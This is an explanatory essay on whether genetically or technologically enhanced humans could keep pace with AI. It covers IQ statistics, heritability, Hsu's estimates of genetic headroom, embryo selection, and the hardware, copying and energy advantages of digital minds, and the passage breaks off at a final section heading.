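# Enhancing Human Intelligence and the Advantage of Machine Minds

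## What the question is and what must be known to follow it

Human intelligence enhancement means raising people's mental ability through biology or technology, such as by choosing among embryos, editing genes or attaching electronics to the brain. Since at least the early 1990s, writers on the subject have asked whether enhanced people could match or stay ahead of the artificial intelligence that computer scientists are trying to build. Some value enhancement for its own sake, while others hope that more capable people would handle the arrival of powerful machines better than today's population will.

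Suppose a woman abler than anyone who has ever lived is looking for a cure for a disease, and so is a company with a program that thinks about as well as a good biologist and never better. The company runs, say, 5,000 copies of the program, each at ten times human speed, so it gets 50,000 years of competent expert work done every calendar year, while the woman does one. If the cure takes a vast amount of reading, planning and checking, the company will easily find it first. If it depends on one idea that no good biologist would have in a lifetime, the company's 50,000 years of work may yield nothing, and the woman may have the idea at thirty. Most real problems require some of this routine work and some ideas that a good biologist would not have.

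A commenter on *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), pointed out that even someone much more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. This also limits her, but the company can assign a copy to each field.

### What a test score means

An IQ is a score on a set of short mental problems. Test makers give the problems to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert the ranks to scores on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, of 15 points. About two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115. Higher scores quickly become rare. About 1 person in 740 is more than 3 SD above the mean (IQ 145), and about 1 in a billion is more than 6 SD above it (IQ 190). If the same curve held up to 7 SD (IQ 205), a person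 above that level would be born about once in 780 billion births, which is several times the number of people ever born.

So an IQ is a rank, and someone at 150 is not one and a half times as able as someone at 100 in any sense that anyone knows how to measure. No test reaches 205, or 7 SD above the mean, because a sample of a few thousand people contains nobody rare enough to calibrate the questions. Any claim about a person at that level is an extrapolation, based on the assumption that whatever separates people at 145 from people at 130 keeps adding up far beyond the range psychologists have observed.

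People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones such as vocabulary and mental rotation. Statisticians extract a common factor from these correlations and call it general intelligence, or g, which IQ scores estimate. But g describes how people differ from one another, and a machine's skills need not be correlated in the same way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, warn that the abilities of AI systems may be "jagged" compared with human ones, far above people on some tasks and below them on others. A single IQ score for such a system would hide these differences.

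The tests also measure at best some of what Bostrom (2009) meant by "intelligence". His short essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with the later book, used the word for the whole range of mental capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. They assume, too, that a person works alone without tools. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge remarked that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. Raw intelligence here means the problem-solving ability of a single mind, setting aside speed, number of copies, knowledge, tools and allies.

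### Heritability

People's scores differ partly because their DNA differs. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences, which *Open problems in human trait genetics* defines as *H*² = Var(*G*)/Var(*P*). The same paper cites estimates from UK Biobank, a large British health study, of around 70% for height and 25% for a score of fluid intelligence, which is reasoning that relies little on prior knowledge. *SRG 4* cites a study that put the genetic share for fluid intelligence in adults at about half. Both estimates for fluid intelligence can be right, because each applies to one test, one population and one method.

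The older method uses twins. As *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* explains, researchers estimate heritability by subtracting the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and doubling the result. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, the heritability estimate is 0.6. Researchers double the difference because fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, so the difference reflects only half of the genetic effect. The method assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings.

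Animal breeders wanted a narrower measure, which Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, give as *h*² = *V*<sub>A</sub>/*V*<sub>P</sub>, where *V*<sub>A</sub> covers only genetic effects that add up. This ratio helps predict how far a population will respond to selective breeding. A polygenic score, which is a prediction from the summed small effects of many genetic variants, is meant to capture the additive part of the variation.

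Heritability describes differences across a population. A heritability of 80% for height therefore does not mean that genes made 80% of any one person's height, as *From observational to dynamic genetics* explains. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* gives the example of the number of fingers on a hand. Genes build the hand, yet much of the variation in finger number comes from accidents with power tools and machines.

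A highly heritable trait can still change a great deal, and overlooking this is the misreading of heritability that matters most for enhancement. Lala and Feldman recount how the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from the high heritability of IQ within a population that social programmes could not reduce the gap in scores between White and non-White Americans. Most geneticists rejected the argument. Feldman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza later showed with mathematical models that what children pick up from their parents can make a trait look highly heritable even when no genes are involved. The heritability of IQ can itself change, rising in young children as their environments become more alike. Although IQ is heritable, average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, or a full standard deviation in fifty years, which is too fast for changes in the gene pool to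 explain. Researchers still argue about the causes, and the candidates include better nutrition, less lead and smaller families.

*Diversity and its causes* sets out the geneticist Richard Lewontin's argument that any split of variation into genetic and environmental parts depends on the genotypes and environments in the sample. A person at 7 SD would have a genotype that no sample has ever contained. High heritability shows that genes contribute to differences among people as they are now, but advocates of genetic enhancement can't infer from it how far an unprecedented combination of the same genes would raise intelligence.

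### Better, faster, or more of them

The word "intelligence" refers to different things in the woman and in the company's program. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the standard terms from Bostrom's 2014 book. A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The company has added speed and numbers. The woman is a step towards quality, though probably a small one, since Bostrom has in mind something like the gap between people and other animals.

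*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, compares this with baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. In its example of how speed differs from numbers, someone who thinks and types ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side will find it only a bit sooner than one. Extra workers help when a job can be split into parts, but they still have to communicate. If every step in a chain of reasoning depends on the one before it, one copy of the company's program would finish in a tenth of the usual time, and the other 4,999 copies would not help. Human groups have one advantage over copies of a single program, because their members know different things and approach problems differently, while the copies may all share the same blind spot.

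Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that speed could not make up for quality. He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and gave the example of a dog whose mind runs extremely fast. He doubted that the dog would reach a single human insight even after living through ten centuries, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired its mind first. The example is weaker evidence about the program in the comparison, which starts as a good expert, because good experts do sometimes arrive at great ideas given long enough. Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, fast copies could do the research that leads to a better kind of mind, and a genius could design faster computers.

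People disagree about how much extra minds add to scientific progress, even when those minds are ordinary human ones. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted entries in four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude from 1800 to 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. He blamed the way science is organised. An experimental physicist replied that the easy results are found first, and that each of his own experiments on graphene had been much harder than the last. The count is weak evidence because people who list great discoveries tend to pick a few per generation, however many there were.

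The bar for a machine also depends on whether it is compared with individuals or groups. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Bostrom counts firms, gossip networks, academic communities and even humankind as a whole as collective intelligences, so a machine has to beat the combined ability of humanity as well as that of a single person. Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that roughly matches the median human on most mental tasks. They set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. To supply as much labour as 20,000 such experts within one year, the company would need 20,000 copies running at tenfold speed, four times what it has, and matching the experts' labour would not by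 itself produce a better result. Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

### Ability and power

None of this is, by itself, power over the world. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and explicitly not for "achieving objectives". If intelligence meant success in reaching one's goals, more of it would bring power by definition, and there would be no need to argue that it does.

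The usual argument for a link is that humans dominate the planet because of their brains, as Bostrom's 2009 essay puts it, and that the fate of chimpanzees therefore depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The human actors that matter most are countries, companies and other groups with technology. The woman in the example may have no laboratory, no money and nobody who listens to her, while the company at least has money for its computers.

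### Enhancing a human and redesigning one

In the stricter sense, enhancing a person means giving them more of a trait that already varies among people. Better childhood nutrition and choosing an embryo with more of the genetic variants that tend to accompany higher scores on intelligence tests both do this. Bostrom's book discusses "spell-checking", the removal of the small harmful mutations that every genome carries. A person with none of these mutations would be new, but each correction would only replace a rare variant with one that most people already have.

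Redesigning a person means giving them something no human has had. Carlsmith lists some of the brain's constraints: about 100 billion neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, signals that travel at a few hundred metres a second, about 20 watts of power, and a skull that everything has to fit into. No known human variant improves on any of these tenfold. Much faster neurons or an implant that gave perfect recall would each be a redesign.

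The border between enhancing humans and redesigning them is blurred in places, but the evidence available for each is very different. A forecast about enhancement can extrapolate from millions of people whose genes and scores differ, though doing so is risky, while a forecast about redesigned humans has no existing population to start from.

### Where the comparison came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument for machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. (*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959.) In 1993 Vinge listed four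 routes to superhuman intelligence, through computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biology, to which he gave a single line. He called the work on networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification" and thought it much easier than pure AI, since the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. Bostrom compared the routes in his 2014 book. According to *SRG 4*, he thought that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, that brain implants were unlikely to lead to superintelligence, and that most routes lead to machine superintelligence anyway. One reader in that discussion replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument and asked whether it still worked. Another answered that the cleverest imaginable wasp still couldn't build a simple computer,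 so being far smarter than one's own kind may not be enough to take the next step.

People have taken four positions on this question. Advocates of biological enhancement hold that people alive today show only a small part of the ability that human genes allow, and that genetic selection or editing could produce people far more able than any of them. Others reply that machines will stay ahead however able people become, because their owners can copy them, speed them up and give them more hardware. Supporters of brain technology would rather connect people to computers, so that people become more capable as computers improve. Some writers deny that intelligence alone has ever decided who holds power, and emphasize culture, institutions and the control of resources.

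## The case that humans could become far more intelligent

The best-known estimate of how intelligent human genes could make a person comes from Stephen Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). Hsu is a theoretical physicist who founded a laboratory at BGI, a Chinese genomics company, to study the genetics of cognition. He thinks some possible genomes would make a person as far beyond John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. The variants in such a genome already exist in people alive today, but no one has ever had them all at once.

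### Hsu's arithmetic

Suppose that variants at 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and that half of all people carry the favourable version at each place. The number of favourable variants in a person then behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with an average of 5,000 and an SD of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. Someone with 5,050 favourable variants is 1 SD above the mean (IQ 115). Someone with 5,300, or 53% of the total, is 6 SD above it, which is roughly where Hsu places von Neumann. A genome with all 10,000 would be 5,000/50 = 100 SD above the mean. The chance of getting such a genome by ordinary reproduction is 1 in 2<sup>10,000</sup>.

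Hsu makes a rougher calculation, assuming 100 extra variants per SD, and gets the same answer. In an article for general readers, Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, he put the result at more than 1,000 IQ points and added that scores may have no meaning in that range. He offered the figure to show how much room there is for improvement, and he said that super-intelligence may be "a distant prospect". His argument depends on 100 SDs being much larger than 6, which means selection or editing could go far past von Neumann before running out of existing variants.

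The figure of 100 SD assumes that every variant has an equal effect, which gives the largest possible answer for a given number of variants. If 100 of the 10,000 had ten times the effect of the others, the figure would fall to about 77 SD. It also assumes that people inherit the variants independently. If favourable variants tended to be inherited together, people would differ more from one another, and 1 SD would cover more than 50 variants. The calculation also leaves out the environment. If genes account for half of the variance in scores, 100 SD of genetic difference comes to about 71 SD of measured IQ.

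Changing the assumed frequency of the variants makes a bigger difference. Hsu's data suggested that most of the variants that matter are fairly rare and harmful, so he also described a toy model in which each of 10,000 harmful variants has a frequency of 10%. The average person then carries 1,000 of them, with an SD of 30, and a genome with none would be about 33 SD above the mean. In this model, everyone has around 90% of the favourable versions.

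The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Hsu's group compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that a pair whose scores differed by 1 SD also differed at about 40 extra places in the genome. If the harmful variants have frequencies of 10% to 20%, this implies roughly 8,000 to 16,000 of them. But the noise in the measurement was 50 to 100 places, larger than the 40 they were trying to detect, and Hsu concluded only that the true number is unlikely to be much above 10,000. The conclusion would hold even if the figure were far off, because the room for improvement grows with the square root of the number of variants. With only 1,000 harmful variants at 10% frequency, there would still be room for about 10 SD of improvement.

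The argument depends most on additivity, the assumption that a variant raises or lowers intelligence by the same amount whatever else is in the genome. Hsu's evidence is that relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share. In the data he cites, IQs correlate at 0.77 for identical twins raised apart, 0.47 for full siblings raised together and 0.05 for adoptive siblings. He also argues from theory that reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so natural selection mostly works on variants that help by themselves. And when two variants each have a frequency of 10%, only about 1% of copies of the genome have both, so interactions between them explain little of the differences between people.

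All of this concerns people who exist. In the toy model, almost everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, while the ideal genome has none. A relationship that looks linear between 900 and 1,100 could curve long before zero, and no study of living people would detect it.

Hsu answers that plant and animal breeders have gone much further than this without hitting a limit. Starting in the late nineteenth century, breeders selected one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low. After more than 100 generations, the strains differed by 32 standard deviations of the original population, and selection was still raising the oil content of the high strain. Farm hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild hens. These results are good evidence that a population's existing variants can combine to produce an organism unlike any of its wild ancestors.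 They are weaker evidence about thinking, because thinking may depend on many more parts of the body working well together than the oil in a maize kernel does, and because the breeders could discard the plants that did badly in each generation.

### Why evolution would have left so much room

One objection is that natural selection should already have raised human intelligence if it helped people's ancestors to survive and have children. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, states this as "Algernon's law", a name that recalls the mouse in Daniel Keyes' novel *Flowers for Algernon*. According to the law, any change to the brain that evolution could have made but didn't must be neutral or bad for reproduction. So if intelligence is an advantage in itself, a change that raises it must either have some other drawback or be one that evolution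 could not have made. Benson-Tilsen, who advocates genetic enhancement and says he is not a trained biologist, thinks there are several ways around this objection.

One is that selection is too weak to keep the genome free of harmful mutations. Every child has some mutations that neither parent had, and most of those that have any effect are harmful. Selection removes a mutation only when its carriers leave fewer descendants. One variant Hsu has cited changes IQ by about 0.3 points, which would hardly ever decide whether someone has children. Thousands of slightly harmful mutations can therefore build up until selection removes them about as fast as new ones arrive. Hsu saw a hint of this in his data, where two people with low scores tended to differ at more places in the genome than two people with high scores. This would be expected if low scores came from rare, scattered harmful variants,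 but the samples were small and the results unpublished.

If this explanation is right, most of the improvement would come from repairing harmful mutations. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who says he is no geneticist, pointed out in Slate Star Codex's *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) that one could then give a child the most common letter at each place in the genome, without knowing which genes affect intelligence. But he was not sure why the physicist Niels Bohr should have had so many fewer mutations than his next-door neighbour. In Hsu's toy model, the difference would not have to be large. Someone 6 SD above the mean would carry about 820 harmful variants, compared with the average person's 1,000, and the ordinary shuffling of parents' genes would occasionally produce that.

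Another explanation is that conditions have changed. Brains use a lot of energy, and food was scarce for most of human history. Alexander gives the example of a variant that adds 20 IQ points but makes babies' heads harder to get through the birth canal. This would have done hunter-gatherers more harm than good, but people with access to caesarean sections might gladly accept it. He also suggests that early humans may have used intelligence mainly to gain status within their group, so being much cleverer than everyone else might have helped them little. Neither explanation rules out variants that raise intelligence but impair something people still need, and Alexander expects that some exist.

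### Many people at 7 SD

Advocates who focus on what laboratories could do this century aim for much less than 100 SD. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom concluded that choosing among embryos would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They expected much larger changes if biologists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then produce embryos, pick the best, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, and repeat this for several generations before any child was born.

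Benson-Tilsen's target for such methods, which he calls strong human intelligence amplification, is many people who are 7 SD above the present mean, a level that probably nobody alive today reaches. He stops there because any change to how humans come into being carries risks, and he sees no need to take more of them than are required to make advanced AI safe. He thinks AI safety depends on philosophical problems that today's population cannot solve in the decades available. He doesn't derive the number 7 from those problems, though, and it is hard to see how anyone could. It marks the point just beyond the ablest people now living, and solving the problems might take less intelligence than that or a great deal more.

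He also wants these people to have qualities such as creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement, and he treats IQ as a very imperfect but measurable proxy for them. Selecting for IQ would improve these qualities only to the extent that the same genes influence them.

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) defended the focus on exceptional people against readers who would rather raise the average. One reader argued that the world already has plenty of good ideas but lacks people to put them into practice. Another said that a charity working against lead poisoning could raise IQs for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen supports removing lead, but the gain comes only once and would not make the ablest people much more intelligent. He thinks that humanity needs both better ideas and better ways of using them, and that curing cancer or making AI safe depends on the ideas. This disagreement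 matters more to the case for strong amplification than the exact number of SDs does, because if the world mostly lacks people to put ideas into practice, cheap improvements for billions of people would do more good than a few thousand geniuses.

### Why he prefers reproductive genetics

In his 2024 overview Benson-Tilsen compared about a dozen methods, summarised in a table whose figures he cheerfully described as made up. He favours methods that copy what already works in nature. There are billions of people with different genomes and different abilities, so researchers can learn which variants go with higher ability without understanding how a brain thinks. (He writes that genetic variation explains more than 7 of every 10 IQ points, which misstates what heritability means, but his argument only needs the variants to predict something.)

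Some of the alternatives require someone to work out how thinking happens and then improve on it. An engineer who connects a computer to a brain has to write code that does something useful for neurons, and Benson-Tilsen says nobody knows how. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a scanned brain as software. He ranks it low, in part because scientists understand little about the slower processes inside neurons and because a half-successful emulation might help someone build the dangerous AI he hopes to prevent. Editing the genes of adults does copy nature, but many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood, and many brain cells would never receive the edits. He puts the optimistic limit at 2 or 3 SD.

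The remaining method is to make a child from a cell whose genome contains many favourable variants. Biologists might get such a cell by editing stem cells, by repeated rounds of selection, or by combining the best chromosomes from several cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks this part is probably not very hard, although he estimates that even aggressive use of the genetic predictors of 2024 would add only about 50 IQ points, less than half of what his goal requires. He thinks the main obstacle is giving the cell the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control which genes it uses. Eggs and sperm acquire these marks as they form in the body, and an embryo needs them to develop normally, but nobody yet knows how to add them reliably to a human cell grown in a laboratory. He also concedes that the child has to grow up and cannot consent, and that this is the most politically contentious method.

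Politics affects how many such people there could be. Benson-Tilsen opposes paying or pressing particular people to have children. He wants parents to choose for their own reasons, even though he hopes their children will benefit humanity. He estimates that roughly 30% of the public favour using the technology to raise intelligence. Some readers of *New cause area* called the whole subject eugenics and wanted their community to condemn it. Another doubted that good intentions would matter much, because developers do not decide how governments use a technology. Benson-Tilsen proposes developing it first in a liberal democracy and making it affordable for anyone. This would help prevent a closed elite but would do little about a dictatorship that adopted the technology later.

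### The hope that abler people would make AI safe

Benson-Tilsen and several others want much more intelligent people mainly because of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent machine built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. A halt would not by itself solve the problem of building such a machine safely. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, describes alignment (getting a mind to pursue the aims its makers intend) as probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers could get right "on the first critical try". Yudkowsky and Soares think more intelligent people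 might have a chance of solving it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment by working longer, because the solution has to work on the "first critical try". Scientists usually learn from failed experiments, but in their view nobody would survive a failure with a superintelligence, so researchers would have to recognise a wrong answer before testing it. In a passage quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, Yudkowsky guessed that unenhanced researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone at the end. If he is right, the company from the earlier example would gain little by running thousands of copies of a merely competent alignment researcher, because the copies would all accept the same wrong answer. But his guess is hard to check. Nobody has shown that people at 7 SD would recognise the mistake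 either, and alignment might turn out to need a long series of experiments that ordinary researchers could carry out.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more limited recommendation than some of their admirers do. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they call enhancement one of many things humanity could invest in after a halt, and the one they currently find most promising. They also urge people to look into several other paths. They expect "modestly smarter" humans to share ordinary human emotions and motives, but Benson-Tilsen's 7 SD is not modest. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, which he wrote as tsvibt (2025), Benson-Tilsen reads Yudkowsky as treating enhancement as perhaps the main way out, provided that something has already delayed AGI for a while.

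MIRI was once less sure that enhancement would help. In *New Paper*, its announcement of Shulman and Bostrom's work, the institute said that repeated embryo selection might be the only kind of intelligence amplification, apart from whole brain emulation, strong enough to change the odds of getting safe AI first, but it could not tell whether it would raise or lower them. A more intelligent humanity might be wiser and more likely to get AI right. It might also build dangerous AI sooner, because many people can work in parallel on making a machine more capable, while the work of making it safe is harder to divide. Benson-Tilsen still takes this worry seriously. In 2026 he wrote that he thought enhancement would probably reduce the danger from AI, but that he was not sure.

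## The case that machines keep the lead however far humans are enhanced

Writers who expect machines to stay ahead start from human limits that a higher IQ would not remove. A person at 7 SD would still have a single brain of about the usual size, need sleep, and spend years at school. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book reprinted by the research group AI Impacts, lists ten advantages of a mind that runs on a computer, five from hardware and five from software.

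### Neurons and chips

A modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times the peak firing rate of a neuron, which is about 200 times a second. Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore take no more than about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for long division.

Signals in the brain travel at 120 metres a second or less, according to Bostrom, and light in an optical cable travels more than a million times faster. He calculates that if a signal has to cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can take up at most about 0.11 cubic metres, whereas an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. A human brain takes up about 1.3 litres, so it could be some 80 times larger before slow signals became a problem on this measure, but the skull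 and the body's energy supply stop it from growing long before that. By contrast, the owner of a data centre can fill a warehouse with processors and connect it to another warehouse.

People can also keep only four or five things in mind at once. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap phone. Brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decay after a few decades.

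The ten-million-fold difference in speed is the most striking of these figures, but also the most misleading. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* looks at the A100, a chip that many AI developers have used. The chip takes at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip efficiently. A multiplication of that size is only 50 times faster than a neuron firing at its peak rate, and a model has to do many in a row to produce each word. If it needed 300, it would write about 33 words a second, roughly ten times as fast as people talk.

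*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives an estimate more generous to the brain. It allows a thousand transistor operations for the work of one neural firing, which would still leave the machine about ten thousand times faster. This is a guess about what hardware could permit, and no one has built a mind that thinks that fast. The essayist Gwern points to chips designed to produce text with very little delay, and argues that AI systems could become much faster than people even if they never became much more intelligent.

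### Six advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds and argue that all of them increase as computers improve. An AI system can take in and produce information faster, and current language models already read several books in seconds. It can think faster, by taking steps in quicker succession or exploring more possibilities in parallel. It can have a much larger working memory and memorise far more. It doesn't depend on one piece of hardware, so its owner can move it to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running. The owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can start or stop copies as needed. Finally, the copies can share what they learn.

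The computing power behind these advantages has grown quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold for the same money, spending on it rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given task to a third. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. They don't claim that the trend will last that long. A more cautious assumption is that only the cost of a fixed task falls, by a factor of four each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Selecting a person's genes before birth does not give them comparable improvements in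 adulthood.

### Learning that stays in one brain

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the most important difference is in how knowledge spreads. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) argues that makers of digital computers use a lot of energy and precision to make every machine follow its program exactly, so the same program can run on any of them. A brain-like system saves energy by exploiting the quirks of its own parts, but what it learns is useless in any other hardware and is lost when its own hardware dies. A teacher can pass on knowledge only by getting the student to imitate what the teacher says and does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

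Digital copies can learn from one another much more directly. Thousands of identical copies of a network each process different data and calculate how to change their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. They then average the changes, so every copy benefits from all the data. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

In a podcast clip, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections would share about a trillion bits in each exchange. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, estimates that people communicate at 2,000 bits a minute and machines at 600 billion (Lawrence, 2026). At those rates, a machine could send a trillion bits in under two minutes, while a person would have to talk for about 950 years. The comparison overstates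 the machine's advantage, because most of those bits encode tiny adjustments to numbers, while one well-chosen sentence can give a colleague the main idea of a proof.

In the OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a physicist disputes Hinton's account. He points out that chatbots do not change their weights as they talk. They seem to learn because the software stores earlier parts of the conversation and feeds them back in. He adds that if copies did learn separately, one might need to raise a weight that another needed to lower. He is right about released models, and Genewein and colleagues also describe today's models as having frozen weights. But Hinton's description fits training, when developers spread the data over many chips and combine the results. Pooling therefore happens mostly before each release, and nothing yet resembles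 Bostrom's picture of a billion copies that update one another every hour. Enhanced people still could not pool what they know in this way at any interval.

### The lead at equal raw intelligence

None of the six advantages is itself better thinking. Working memory comes closest, since Bostrom suggests that a mind able to hold much more at once might simply see relationships that people have to work out. The other five would help a mediocre thinker as much as a brilliant one, so enhancing human intelligence doesn't remove them.

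Suppose the company's program is exactly as able as the enhanced woman from the opening example. She works 2,000 hours a year. A copy of the program running nonstop at ten times human speed does 87,600 hours of thinking in a year. A thousand copies do 87.6 million hours, or 43,800 of her working years. (The opening example credited each copy with only ten years of work a year because it ignored the nights, weekends and holidays she takes off.) Even if there were a thousand people like her, the company would have almost 44 times as many hours as they would. It could double its total by buying more computers, while doubling the number of enhanced adults would take a generation.

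The example assumes equal ability, so it cannot show that machines would stay ahead *however* far people were enhanced. If people became much better thinkers than any program, the company's millions of hours of thought might be too low in quality to match theirs. Defenders of the machines' lead therefore also need a reason to expect the quality of machine thought to improve. Bostrom offers two. Programmers can change one thing in a copy, test it, and delete the copy if it gets worse, which nobody could do to a person. They could also add specialised parts. The human brain has dedicated machinery for vision, which is why seeing feels easy, but it has none for programming or engineering. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that advantages of this sort might matter more than speed and memory, though they are harder to predict. No physical figures support them as the speed of light supports the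 claim about signals. Hsu's estimate that humans have room for 100 SD of improvement is no firmer, so nobody can say which side would reach the higher quality of thought.

### What it costs to run a mind

Brains need very little power for the computing they do. A brain runs between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion connections on 20 watts, according to *Hostages* (2026), while the largest artificial networks have at most about a trillion adjustable numbers. *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023) compares the brain with Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which did 1,194 quadrillion calculations a second on 22.7 megawatts. The paper gives an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 38 quadrillion a second. By that estimate, Frontier did as much computing as about 31 brains but used as much power as more than a million.

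At Frontier's efficiency, a machine that did as much computing as a brain would need about 720 kilowatts. The thousand copies in the example, running at ten times human speed, would need 7.2 gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. This would severely limit how many copies the company could run. The copies might still be worth paying for, because at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity for 2,000 hours of thought would cost about $72,000, less than many experts earn for the same hours.

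These sums are very rough. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) cites an estimate that simulating a brain would take more than a quintillion calculations a second, about 26 times the figure above. That would raise the electricity bill to nearly $2 million for each working year. The cost could also be lower, because Frontier's speed is measured for high-precision arithmetic that neural networks don't need, and a program might think as well as a person with far less computation than a brain performs.

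Chips also have room to improve. Figures in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) imply that each switch in a modern computer uses a few thousand times the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information. Engineers could perhaps save more energy by imitating the brain. But if Hinton is right, a computer that saved energy by relying on the quirks of its own parts could not pass exact copies of its knowledge to other machines, so the company would have to teach each one separately. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed explain in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that they hope to build a mind with a trillion adjustable numbers that runs on 20 watts and never stops learning, but they have not yet done so.

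### Learning from few examples

Children learn to talk from a small fraction of the words that developers feed to a language model. A fair comparison is hard, because a child also sees and touches the things people are talking about, and because evolution may have done some of the learning in advance. In his lecture *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein observed that the computing used to train large models was approaching what a human brain does in a lifetime. When someone in the audience replied that he should also count billions of years of evolution, he answered that the human genome compresses to about 700 megabytes, which limits how much evolution can have handed down. That could still be enough to hold a very good method of learning.

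If people do learn more efficiently, copying makes up for much of the difference. Suppose the program needs 10,000 times as many examples as a medical student. Every new student has to start from the beginning, but the company has to supply the program's examples only once. If it then runs 10,000 copies, it has used one student's worth of examples per copy.

Copying a program doesn't help when there are too few examples to learn from. If only forty people have ever had a disease, a thousand copies of a program that needs a million cases still have only those forty. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers can often generate more data by simulation, but that requires a good simulator, and there isn't one for a disease that nobody understands. Enhanced people might be most useful here, if higher ability lets people learn more from the same few cases.

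### Hours that do not add up

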